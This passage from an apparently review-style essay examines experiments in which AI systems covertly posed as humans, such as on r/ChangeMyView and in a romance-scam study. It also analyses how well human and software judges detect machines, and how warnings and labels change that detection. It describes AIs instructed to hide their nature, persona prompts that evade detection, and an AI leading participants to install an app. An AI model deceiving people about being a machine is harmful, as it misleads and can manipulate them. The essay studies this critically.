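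Gressel and colleagues received approval on similar grounds. Their ethics board accepted that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, that telling participants in advance would defeat the purpose, and that the study was not feasible without deception. It also accepted their plan to debrief participants immediately and let them delete their data. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, checked the conversations twice a day and had rules for stopping them.

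A covert field experiment can meet the association's first condition but has difficulty meeting the last. Forum members who do not know about a study can't leave it or ask for their data back. Researchers may also be unable to find everyone who read a comment. The r/ChangeMyView moderators announced the experiment weeks after it had ended.

Consent does not settle every question about the other studies, however. Yan and colleagues did not tell participants that some teammates were artificial, while Gressel and colleagues falsely told theirs that both partners were people. Many people consider a lie worse than an omission, but the difference here is smaller than it seems because the AIs in both studies had instructions to conceal what they were. A participant who asked one directly would have received a false answer.

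Gressel and colleagues call their method "authorized deception". In research ethics, this term usually means that participants agree in advance to a study that may mislead them. In their study, the ethics board gave the authorisation. Chakraborty and colleagues' consent form is closer to the usual meaning, since every student knew that some other members might be AI, and could decline to join.

A debriefing also can't undo everything. It can fairly easily correct a false belief about a teammate from a ten-minute chat, but learning after a week of friendly conversation that a partner never existed may be upsetting. One participant in the romance-scam study found the model's company "almost addictive". Participants were also wrong about the human partner, who played an invented character and followed a plan to gain their trust.

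### Legal duties to disclose AI

European law now makes some kinds of concealment harder to defend. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The exceptions are when this is obvious from the circumstances and for some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. People must be told by the time of their first interaction, so a debriefing at the end would come too late.

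The rule did not yet apply when the Zurich, teamwork and romance-scam experiments took place. It may not cover every similar experiment in future either, because the Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A chatbot that a university builds for one experiment could qualify. It is less clear whether a commercial chatbot with few changes would, so researchers using one would need legal advice before relying on the exclusion.

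A narrower California law, in force since 2019, prohibits people from using a bot to mislead somebody about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would apply to a hidden sales agent, but probably not to an artificial teammate that discusses a film plot.

### What consent costs in realism

A covert-partner experiment doesn't warn participants about machines, but they still know that researchers are studying them, and they have to talk to the partners they are given. A real scammer first has to get a stranger to answer a message, which most people can ignore. In the romance-scam study, participants had already promised to spend time with both partners every day. The 46% installation rate for the model's app is therefore not an estimate of how many members of the public would install it.

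A university's involvement may itself create trust. People might reasonably assume that researchers have checked the partners and would not let anyone recommend a dangerous app. This should raise trust in the human and the model alike, so it is a much smaller problem for comparing the two than for estimating how often people outside a study would comply.

Ethics rules also keep the stakes low. The participants risked a few minutes with an unwanted app, whereas victims of romance-baiting can lose their savings. People may become more suspicious when somebody asks for a large sum, so success with a small request is limited evidence that a large one would work.

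Repeated deception is another problem, because people who learn that one study misled them may distrust the next. Experimental economists generally avoid deceiving participants for this reason. The concern applies especially to sites such as Prolific, where the same people take part in many studies. In the teamwork experiment, participants mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI, despite receiving no warning. Their suspicion may have come from earlier studies or from ordinary life online, but the experiment's results can't show which.

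Researchers could recover some realism by asking members of an existing forum to consent, months in advance, to experiments whose details they would learn later. Members would then meet a machine at an unknown time while pursuing their own interests. But most forum discussions are open to everyone, so the machine's comments would also reach people who never agreed to take part.

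## The case that these tests measure the judge

Researchers usually treat a person's failure to notice a machine as the machine's success. Sceptics reply that the person may have been a poor judge, and that a better one would have detected the machine. This objection is older than language models, but for decades nobody could test it properly because there was no other kind of judge to compare with people. Software can now classify the same texts, which makes that comparison possible.

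### An experiment designed to find nothing

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the computer scientists Hayes and Ford (1995) compare the imitation game to the beginner's mistake in psychology of designing an experiment to detect no difference. A machine passes when the judge can't distinguish it from a person, but nobody can say how hard the judge should look. A pass may therefore mean that the machine is very good or that the judge didn't ask the questions that would have exposed it. To rule out the second explanation, one would first have to know which questions those are, and that leads to the kind of argument about what counts as intelligence that Turing had hoped to avoid.

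Their example comes from Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, so a woman may say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man says "red". A judge who knows this can catch a man who would fool another judge. The man can learn the words too, but researchers may later find other differences, so the game has no fixed level of difficulty.

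Judges' expectations also change. When ELIZA appeared in the 1960s, some people found its conversation quite human. By the first Loebner contest in 1991, any hint of ELIZA's habits gave a program away at once. Hayes and Ford conclude that such a contest ends up testing how well people can tell humans from machines that imitate them.

Part of their criticism does not fit current tests. They complain that the game registers only complete success, but a win rate also records partial success. Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA shows that their interrogators looked hard enough to find a crude machine, though not that they looked as hard as anyone could.

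### Untrained judges and a convenient disguise

Shieber, a referee at the first Loebner contest, saw how much the judge mattered. The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. Five of them took Joseph Weintraub's winning program for a person. Computer experts, though, could easily tell the programs from the people, because many programs used ELIZA's old trick of repeating the judge's sentences with the pronouns changed.

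Yet the judges did better than this suggests. They gave 60 verdicts on the six programs and 20 on the two human players. They called a program human eight times, so their hit rate for identifying programs was 87%. Three judges called one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, a computer. If no judge made that mistake about the other human, the false-alarm rate was 15%, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 across all six programs and about 1.0 for Weintraub's program alone.

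These figures are rough because each judge ranked all eight players together. The organisers had also said that at least two players were human, and technical problems had left exactly two humans. A judge who followed the instructions and mistook a human for a computer therefore had to call at least one program human, so the rules may have caused a few of the errors.

Shieber attributes Weintraub's success to his choice of topic, "whimsical conversation", which let judges excuse nonsense as whimsy. He compares this to PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at picking out the program, because real paranoid patients also give irrelevant answers. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, responded with a parody in which he announced a model of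 a patient who never answers and pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

Weizenbaum's joke is also a problem for the sceptics' argument. No judge could tell his typewriter from a silent patient, because neither produces anything to judge. An unimpressive machine can therefore pass even with a good judge, if the human it imitates is easy enough to copy.

### What a prepared judge could ask

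In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French proposes that the judge survey a group of people the day before the game. She might ask them to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would dislike the first and find the second rather sweet, because it resembles words like "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge then puts 50 to 100 such questions to both witnesses and chooses as the human the one whose answers are closer to the survey average.

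French calls these questions *subcognitive* because the answers depend on associations people are not aware of. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread", so in another version the judge measures how quickly each witness does this. French argues that a computer would always fail such tests unless it had experienced the world as people do.

He later repeated the claim for any "rigorously administered" test in *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000). On this view, a machine can pass only if the judge is not rigorous. He also writes in *The Turing Test* (French, 2000) that failing "proves nothing", since many intelligent people would fail too in the computer's place.

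In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a simple algorithm using statistics about text could answer such questions without a body. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, so French's prediction seems less likely to hold than it did in 1990. But the interrogators in the three-party games did not test it. They had no survey to compare answers with, and most made small talk. Timing a witness's responses would not have helped either, because the software delayed the machine's replies.

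### Whether the signs are in the text

A judge's bias may come from the faculty people use to understand one another in everyday life. *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (Watt, 1996) argues that this faculty evolved, and that it also affects how readily people see a mind in a machine. Watt proposed an *inverted* Turing test, in which a machine is the judge, to study this more directly.

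Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, use the inverted test to separate two reasons a judge might fail. The machine's text may contain nothing that distinguishes it from human text (a failure of *encoding*), or it may contain distinguishing signs that the judge does not use (a failure of *readout*). They regard only a failure of encoding as strong evidence that the machine's writing matches a person's.

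The researchers used a psychological test called Strange Stories. Each story involves something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and ends with a question about what a character is thinking or doing. They kept only correct answers, so that a mistake couldn't reveal whether a human or a machine wrote the answer. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which produced 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

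They then recruited 3,824 people through Prolific, and each person judged one pair. Some had to pick the human answer and others the AI answer. Each GPT model also judged the pairs that contained its own answers. The table gives the researchers' d′ values.

| Judge | Asked to pick | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People | Human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
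| The GPT model itself | AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The GPT model itself | Human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

The values for people mean that an unbiased judge would be right about 75% and 71% of the time with GPT-4, and 65% and 55% with GPT-5. To measure how much information the texts contained, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors. It was right about 98% of the time with GPT-4 and 93% with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers therefore still contained signs that a machine had written them, and people missed most of these signs. This is the most direct support for the sceptics so far.

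Many of these people seem to have gone wrong by looking for signs of an earlier machine, like the Loebner judges who had learned to recognise ELIZA. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than humans did, and people correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not unusually long, but people still gave weight to length and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become better clues. Frequent chatbot users did better when they had to pick GPT-5's answer, but not when they had to pick the human one.

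Even the wording of the question mattered. Each pair contained one human answer and one AI answer, so identifying one also identified the other. With GPT-5, people asked to pick the human answer were right about ten percentage points less often than people asked to pick the AI answer. Interrogators in a three-party Turing test also have to pick the human. If the wording has the same effect in conversation, a machine's win rate depends partly on whether researchers ask interrogators to pick the human or the machine.

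The main limit of this evidence is that people judged fixed answers and couldn't ask the author anything. The models also weren't told to sound human. A persona prompt might remove many of the signs the classifier used, since a machine can easily make typing errors on purpose. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, while the people received no training.

A classifier also can't prove that signs are absent. It can show that they exist by succeeding, but it might fail only because the researchers gave it the wrong 12 features. Hayes and Ford asked what would have happened if a human judge had looked harder, and the same question applies to software.

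### Turning a win rate into a sensitivity

Three-party win rates can also be converted into d′. Suppose that each witness leaves an impression of how human it seems, and that these impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the human's impression is d′ higher than the machine's. The interrogator picks whichever witness seems more human, so she is right when the human's impression minus the machine's is above zero. That difference has an average of d′ and, because it combines two independent sources of variation, a standard deviation of √2. Therefore

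d′ = √2 × z(judge accuracy)

The judge's accuracy is 100% minus the machine's win rate. This assumes she doesn't favour one position on the screen over the other.

| Machine in the five-minute games | Win rate | Judge accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | +0.5 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | −0.9 |

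ELIZA's value is close to the 1.2 from the two-party experiment, so the two forms of the test roughly agree about how well people can detect it. Zhao and colleagues use a different scale. They subtract one z value from another, as in a two-party test, and for paired answers this gives results √2 times as large. On the scale used here, their figures for people become about 1.0 and 0.8 with GPT-4, and 0.5 and 0.2 with GPT-5. GPT-5's own values as a judge become about 1.5 and 1.4. (These may be too low. The researchers say they calculated d′ separately for each pair, with only four judgments in each order, and corrected perfect scores downwards. On their scale, no pair could then score above about 2.6.)

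The negative value for GPT-4.5 is almost as far from zero as ELIZA's positive one because interrogators could distinguish the model from the human but usually mistook one for the other. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right in 73% of games.

GPT-4.5 therefore matched the interrogators' idea of a person more closely than the human witnesses did. GPT-4 made a mistake similar to the interrogators' when it acted as a judge in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. It had to pick the human answer and treated greater length as a sign that a person wrote it, and its d′ was −1.11.

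A value near zero is harder to interpret, because it describes the group as a whole. If half the interrogators were good judges and the other half drew the opposite conclusions from the same signs, their results would cancel out. LLaMa's −0.2 therefore doesn't rule out that some interrogators could recognise it.

Sceptics go too far if they conclude that the test measures only the judges. Adding a persona to GPT-4.5's instructions moved its converted score from +0.5 to −0.9 with interrogators from the same two groups. A win rate depends on both the machine and the judges, so researchers can learn about either by holding the other constant.

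### Software that judges the same conversations

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) kept the same machines but changed the judge. They took 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games, leaving out the shortest, and asked various programs which conversation in each pair had a human witness. Cameron Jones, who ran the original games with Bergen, is one of the researchers.

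| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

No single program was the best judge of every machine. GPTZero is a commercial detector that, according to Hager and colleagues, relies on how likely a language model would be to produce a given text. The persona hardly affected it. But its accuracy was only 59% against ELIZA, which isn't a language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

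The persona prompt told the machine to leave out full stops and apostrophes and usually reply in fewer than five words. These instructions made the machine harder to recognise for both people and the two leading language models, so humans are evidently not the only judges fooled by a casual young persona. Weaker language models did worse than the human interrogators overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 45% to 47% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 40%, which is significantly worse than guessing.

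GPTZero's results also allow a rough check of the √2 formula. When it judged conversations one at a time, it was right 77% of the time. For an unbiased judge, this means a d′ of about 1.5. The formula then predicts an accuracy of about 86% with pairs, and the actual figure was 89%.

The comparison with people is not quite even. The interrogators had to hold two conversations at once within five minutes, whereas the programs read the finished transcripts and benefited from the interrogators' questions. The best language models tested were also newer than the machines they judged, and Hager and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have seen text from those machines in training. Their success doesn't show that they would recognise a machine of their own generation.

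*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) is a much larger study. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three involved language, such as captioning an image or holding a conversation, and three involved vision, such as estimating colours. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

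People labelled AI-written captions as AI 46% of the time and AI conversations 47% of the time. These hit rates don't measure skill without the matching false-alarm rates. But even simple AI judges distinguished human from AI responses better than people did. In most tests, the researchers trained the AI judges on labelled human and machine responses, while the human judges received no training.

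Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave people feedback and retrained a classifier on only as many examples as those people had seen. People then did better than the classifier at judging colour estimates, but the classifier still did better on the other two vision tasks. Part of the machine judges' advantage therefore comes from practice, and human judges might improve with more.

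Most of the judges in this study rated a single response or a fixed conversation. In a smaller live test, judges who could question both sides distinguished GPT-3.5-Turbo from a human every time. They no longer did so with LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct after the researchers disabled its safeguards. Asking questions clearly helped judges detect one model, but it was not a reliable way to detect both.

The study also found little relation between how well systems imitated people and how they did on conventional measures of AI performance. This supports Hayes and Ford's earlier warning that an imitation game rewards skill at giving the right impression and that its winner would be an "artificial con artist".

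### When the human judge is the right instrument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the Loebner prize committee, accepted that the contest would reveal little about AI for a long time. He told Shieber that it might meanwhile teach something about social psychology. Shieber answered that the contest was not designed as a controlled experiment, so it could not support firm conclusions about psychology either. His objection was fair at the time, but it doesn't apply to later games with random assignment and preregistered hypotheses.

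Dennett's remark points to the best reply to the sceptics. The most sensitive judge available, which may well be a program, is the best choice for testing whether a machine writes exactly as people do. But a human judge is the right choice for studying what happens to people when they meet the machine. A fraudulent message that GPTZero would flag can still deceive a victim who doesn't use GPTZero, so a study of fraud needs to measure the victim's poor judgement too.

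The reply works only if the judges resemble the people the researcher wants to know about. LLaMa with the persona did much better against Prolific workers than against students, so neither result describes people in general. The same machine may also get different results later, as people get used to newer machines. Accepting the reply also means giving up any claim about intelligence, because a machine can deceive many people by exploiting their outdated ideas about how machines write.

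People could also use a program such as GPTZero, but it would help less than they might expect from its 89% accuracy. A forum user usually sees one account at a time, with no human conversation to compare it with, and GPTZero was right 77% of the time without that comparison. If it misjudges humans and machines at the same rate, and 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are machines, it would flag about 39 of the machines and 219 of the 950 people, so only 15% of the flagged accounts would be machines. Forum comments are usually longer than these chat messages, which may make detection easier, but users would still have to decide which warnings to believe.

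## Whether warning people changes what they detect

GPTZero flags particular accounts, but people can also be warned more generally that machines may be present, as the judge in every Turing test is. Defenders of controlled tests think this is the hardest test for a machine, because nobody questions a stranger more closely than a judge who is looking for a machine. If the judge can't identify it, they argue, people who suspect nothing should do no better. Defenders of field experiments reply that a machine on a forum rarely meets anyone who questions it that closely, so the judge's score is a poor guide to how it would do there.

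The disagreement depends largely on what a warning changes. It may only lower the judge's criterion for calling someone a machine, so that she catches more machines but also accuses more humans. Or it may also raise her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell machines from humans, by leading her to ask better questions or pay closer attention.

### How rarity changes a judge's verdicts

Even a judge whose skill never changes should behave differently in a game and on a forum. Suppose that humans leave impressions centred on 0 and machines leave impressions centred on d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. A share p of her possible partners are machines (the base rate). She makes the fewest mistakes if she says "machine" whenever an impression of strength x is more likely to come from a machine than from a human:

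p × φ(x − d′) > (1 − p) × φ(x)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Dividing one height by the other and taking logarithms turns this into a simple rule. She should say "machine" when x is above

x* = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′ + d′/2

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the average human and the average machine. The other term, which equals the criterion c, is how far the base rate moves the cut-off from that midpoint. The table applies the rule to a skilled judge with a d′ of 2.

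| | Game (half are machines) | Forum (2% are machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off x* | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Machines she catches | 84% | 17% |
| Humans she accuses | 16% | 0.2% |

The same person therefore catches most machines in the game but misses most on the forum, and she is right to accuse less readily there. In 1,000 forum encounters, she would catch three or four of the 20 machines and accuse one or two humans. If she kept the cut-off from the game, she would catch 17 machines but accuse about 155 humans, so nine in ten of her accusations would be wrong.

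The effect is even stronger when the machine is harder to recognise. At a d′ of 1.2, roughly the value for ELIZA in the two-party experiment, the best judge on this forum would catch fewer than one machine in 200. At GPT-4's d′ of 0.34, she should almost never accuse anyone.

The rule assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a machine were 49 times as bad as accusing a human, the best cut-off on the forum would return to 1.0. That much caution might be reasonable for someone about to send her savings to a stranger, but there is little reason for it in an argument about films.

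### Suspicions that nobody records

The calculation also assumes that everyone considers whether a partner is a machine and reports any suspicion. On a forum, the share of encounters that end in a visible accusation equals the share of people who wonder whether their partner is a machine, multiplied by the share of those who conclude that it is, multiplied by the share of those who then say so.

Suppose that a quarter of users ask the question and a third of those who suspect a machine say so. The skilled judge's 17% then falls to about 1.4%. A warning could raise any of the three shares, and a count of accusations would not show which one had changed.

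Researchers can uncover some unspoken suspicions by asking people afterwards. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people held a video call without knowing that their partner was an AI, then were asked how long they had taken to realise. Some reported less than ten seconds and others said they had never noticed. But people could learn from the question that their partner was an AI, so they may remember more suspicion than they felt.

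Asking neutrally whether each partner was human or AI avoids this problem. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), researchers asked this of teammates who had not been warned about AI and found a d′ of only 0.117, where 0 is chance. But even a neutral question makes people judge partners they had never wondered about.

### What the psychiatrists knew about PARRY

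Researchers disagreed about warnings when they tested PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) note that Turing never specified what the interrogator knows before the game. They had found it unwise to mention a computer, because judges then asked questions meant to expose a program and neglected diagnostic questions.

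The psychologist Robert Abelson proposed a test in which the judge isn't warned that a machine may take part. For example, a judge tries to tell a man from a woman, and in some rounds a computer secretly takes the man's place. If the judge picks out the woman about as often in those rounds as in the others, the computer has imitated the man well. This design gives the judge a question with a right answer, but it doesn't show whether she would have recognised a machine.

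For PARRY, the researchers replaced the man-or-woman question with a rating of paranoia from 0 to 9. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a human patient and the program by teletype. Nobody told them about the simulation, though some suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts without knowing that a computer was involved. Of the 41 psychiatrists, 15 gave the program the higher final rating, 20 gave the patient the higher one and six rated them equally.

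Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, then asked new judges to identify the machine. They sent 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, and told them that one of the two was a computer model. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 (51%) were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists (48%).

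These experiments can't be used to compare warned and unwarned judges. The unwarned psychiatrists rated paranoia and never said which patient was a machine, so there is no unwarned detection rate to compare with the 51%. Some popular histories merge the experiments and report that the 33 psychiatrists identified the program 48% of the time, but the 48% figure is for the computer scientists.

The warning also came after the interviews, so the warned judges had to work with answers to ordinary clinical questions. Colby and Hilf conceded that their program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

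Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) describes a control that casts more doubt on the 51% figure. The researchers built a version of PARRY that ignored what the interviewer said and chose at random from PARRY's usual replies. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a patient's, only 34 identified the program. Colby concluded that a test must be weak if such a poor model can pass it.

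Yet when the same survey asked psychiatrists to rate specific traits, they judged the random version more bizarre than the patients, more disordered in its thinking and worse at understanding language. They noticed the differences but apparently did not take them as signs of a computer. A warning may therefore help judges little if they don't know how the machine differs from the people it imitates.

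### Judges who can only read

Most people who see a comment on a forum never reply, so they have to judge its author by how the author responds to others, as Colby and Hilf's judges did. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues studied this situation with 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's two-party games of 2023. Half the transcripts had a human witness. In the *displaced* test, 109 psychology students each read 50 transcripts. In the *inverted* test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the judges.

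Like the original interrogators, all the judges knew that some witnesses were machines, but the judges could not ask questions.

| Judge | Correct overall | Best GPT-4 witness judged human | Humans judged AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 64.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% | 78% | 42% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 36.4% | 71% | 65% |

(Later in the paper, Rathi and colleagues give the students' overall accuracy as 58.2%. This is probably a slip, because 58.2% is also the share of human witnesses whom the students judged human.)

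The students recognised ELIZA 85% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.2, the same as for live interrogators in the 2024 experiment. Being unable to ask questions seems to have mattered little with such a crude machine. But with the best GPT-4 witness, the students did worse than guessing, with a d′ of about −0.6.

The comparison has weaknesses. The original interrogators came from social media, so the students may simply have been worse or less motivated judges. The researchers also chose the transcripts so that about half the original verdicts on the best GPT-4 witness were "human", so the 50.9% in the table is partly a result of that selection. Interrogators could also end a game once they felt sure, so short transcripts may contain the most revealing answers, which could explain why the students did worse on longer ones.

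If the drop in accuracy is real, a general warning should help forum readers less than it helps interrogators, because readers can't ask questions to test a suspicion and can only reread the comment. Practice may make up for some of this disadvantage. The students improved as they went along, without being told whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in a row with its earlier verdicts in view, though that is a small sample.

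### Experiments that vary the warning

Unlike these studies, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) assigned the warning at random, but it used videos instead of conversations. The researchers showed 1,093 people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips. The other two saw four genuine clips and a *deepfake*, a realistic fake video made with machine learning. The researchers warned one of these two groups beforehand that at least one clip was a deepfake.

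Without a warning, 32.9% of viewers who saw the deepfake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. In the warned group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, and the remaining 78.4% picked at least one genuine clip. The warned viewers had some skill, since those who picked a single clip chose the deepfake 39% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

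These figures don't show how much the warning helped, because the groups answered different questions. The researchers asked unwarned viewers whether they noticed anything unusual, which could include a strange joke, but asked warned viewers which clips were fake. The warning also said that at least one clip was a deepfake, which practically required viewers to call a clip fake. Giving a fourth group a less definite warning and showing them only genuine clips would have shown how many false accusations a warning causes by itself.

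Another of their results fits the idea that awareness mainly shifts the criterion. Among unwarned viewers, those who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something unusual, but the presence of the deepfake did not significantly increase their reports, so they seem to have been more suspicious in general rather than better at detecting it.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, includes a study of conversations in which the difference was much larger. People who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't told. On its face, this is the best evidence that a warning helps.

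How much skill an accuracy of 85% shows depends on the share of partners who were human. If half were, suspicion alone couldn't raise accuracy above 50%, so scoring 85% would require skill. If all the partners were chatbots, a judge could score 85% by calling most of them AI. The two accuracy figures are consistent with either skill or suspicion, and telling which is responsible would require each group's false-alarm rate, meaning how often its judges mistook humans for AI.

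In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some participants to read a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views. The experiment measured how far their views moved, so it can't show whether the warning affected detection.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), the warning about AI detection went to writers. Several stopped using a chatbot altogether, and judges then picked the warned writers' texts as the human ones slightly more often than chance. A public notice on a forum would reach both writers and readers, so it could change how people write as well as how closely they read.

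### When people accuse humans

Judges sometimes mistake humans for machines, and several studies report how often. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers wrongly labelled human-written posts as AI in 48 of about 214 verdicts. AI had altered three quarters of the posts they judged, yet they called these posts human as often as they called them AI, so they were not especially suspicious.

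| Study | Judges | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| *Perceived Trust and Transparency* | Readers labelling LinkedIn posts | 22% of verdicts on human posts |
| Yan and colleagues | Unwarned teammates, asked afterwards | 28% of verdicts on humans |
| Jones and Bergen (two-party, 2024) | Warned interrogators | 33% of verdicts on humans |
| Rathi and colleagues | Warned readers of transcripts | 42% of verdicts on humans |
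| Chakraborty and colleagues | Warned students in human-only threads | 61% of people suspected somebody |
| Lewis and colleagues | Viewers warned of at least one fake | 78% of people accused a genuine clip |

The last two rows count people who made at least one mistake, so their rates are higher than those for single verdicts. Across the studies in the table, false accusations are common whenever researchers ask for a verdict, even from people who had no warning. The table doesn't prove that warnings cause false accusations, because the studies also differ in many other ways.

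In the Thanksgiving discussions that Chakraborty and colleagues ran, students were almost as suspicious in human-only threads as in threads with AI agents. Counting suspicions in the AI threads as hits and those in the human-only threads as false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.1. The warning in the consent form may explain much of this suspicion, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

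Some people are also more likely than others to be accused of being machines. Colby and colleagues found in informal experiments that ordinary judges couldn't tell a simple program from a person who joked around or ignored the usual rules of conversation. Unusual knowledge can raise suspicion too, as it did for the astrologer on *The Circle* after the players received their warning.

Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that a warning can make accusations more or less trustworthy. An accusation becomes more trustworthy only if the share of machines caught grows by a larger factor than the share of humans accused. When the skilled judge in the forum example lowers her cut-off from 2.9 to 1.0, she catches about five times as many machines but accuses about a hundred times as many humans, so her accusations become less trustworthy. A warning that only makes people more suspicious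 would have a similar effect.

A field study that counts only complaints can't measure how often people mistake humans for machines, because the researchers don't know which accounts other than their own belong to humans. The absence of complaints on r/ChangeMyView also doesn't show that readers couldn't recognise the machines. Readers might have done fairly well in a controlled test but thought machines too rare on the forum to accuse anyone.

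### Varying the warning and the base rate together

To settle the matter, researchers would have to put the same machine in the same setting and randomly vary both the warning and the share of machines. They could set up many online communities whose members had agreed to take part in a study without knowing its details. The share of machines would be zero in some communities, 2% in others, and half in the rest. At each share, some communities would receive no warning, some would be told that machines might be present, and some would be told the true share. The researchers would have to assign warnings by community rather than by member, because a warned member would probably tell the others.

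At the end, every member would answer the same questions about a mixture of human and machine partners. For each partner, members would report whether they had wondered if it was a machine before anyone asked, what they had concluded, and whether they had told anybody. Their answers would show which members had never wondered and which had wondered but told no one.

If the warning raised hits and false alarms but left d′ unchanged, it would have made judges more suspicious but no better at telling machines from people, and their hit rate in a game would be a poor guide to detection in an ordinary forum. If d′ also rose, the game would be a harder test for machines, as its defenders say. If people who received the same warning judged differently depending on the true share of machines, that would suggest they learn from experience how common machines are.

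An experiment comparing different warnings would need many verdicts if machines are rare. To estimate a detection rate of about 17% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 220 verdicts on machines. If only 2% of all verdicts are on machines, they would have to collect about 11,000 verdicts for each kind of warning, and more if one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

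A cheaper experiment could at least separate the effect of better questions from the effect of suspicion. Warned and unwarned interviewers would question the same machine and the same people. New judges would then read both sets of transcripts. Half would learn about the machine before reading and half only afterwards. Colby and Hilf tried only one of these four combinations, unwarned interviewers with warned readers.

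## Whether influence depends on passing as human

Some studies that conceal a machine's identity measure influence instead of detection. Changed minds or compliance in these studies don't necessarily show that the deception worked, because the machine may have persuaded people by arguing well. People often treat such results as signs of successful deception, as some press reports did with the deltas from the Reddit experiment. Labeling the machine should remove much of its effect if it succeeds mainly because people take it for a person, but would do little if it succeeds because it argues well.

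### Crossing the author with the label

To separate these explanations, researchers need to show readers messages written by people and by machines, and randomly vary what they tell readers about who wrote each one. The table gives invented results for four groups of readers. Each figure is the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale.

| Actual author | Readers told "a person wrote this" | Readers told "a machine wrote this" |
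|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 4 |
| Machine | 10 | 8 |

The effect of concealment is the difference between the machine's two figures, 10 − 8 = 2 points. The effect of authorship is the difference between machine and person under the same label, 4 points. The person's messages also lose 2 points when readers think a machine wrote them, so these readers are marking down machines in general. If her messages had lost nothing, the machine label would probably be drawing attention to some weakness in the machine's own writing.

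On r/ChangeMyView, the Zurich team compared hidden machines with people, which corresponds to the 10 and the 6. If the labelled machine scored 3 instead of 8, concealment would add 7 points, and an open machine would persuade less than an open human. The Zurich team would still have seen the same 10 and 6.

Outside experiments, people often conceal a machine's authorship by saying nothing about the author, so a full design would add a group that sees no label. That group's results would depend on who readers assume is writing. Forum users will mostly assume it is a person, while people who open a chat window on a company's website may expect a machine.

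### Labels on political arguments

Early studies disagreed about how much AI labels reduce persuasiveness. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which readers judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, and another in which the penalty was minimal for messages matched to the reader's personality. However, readers can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their minds.

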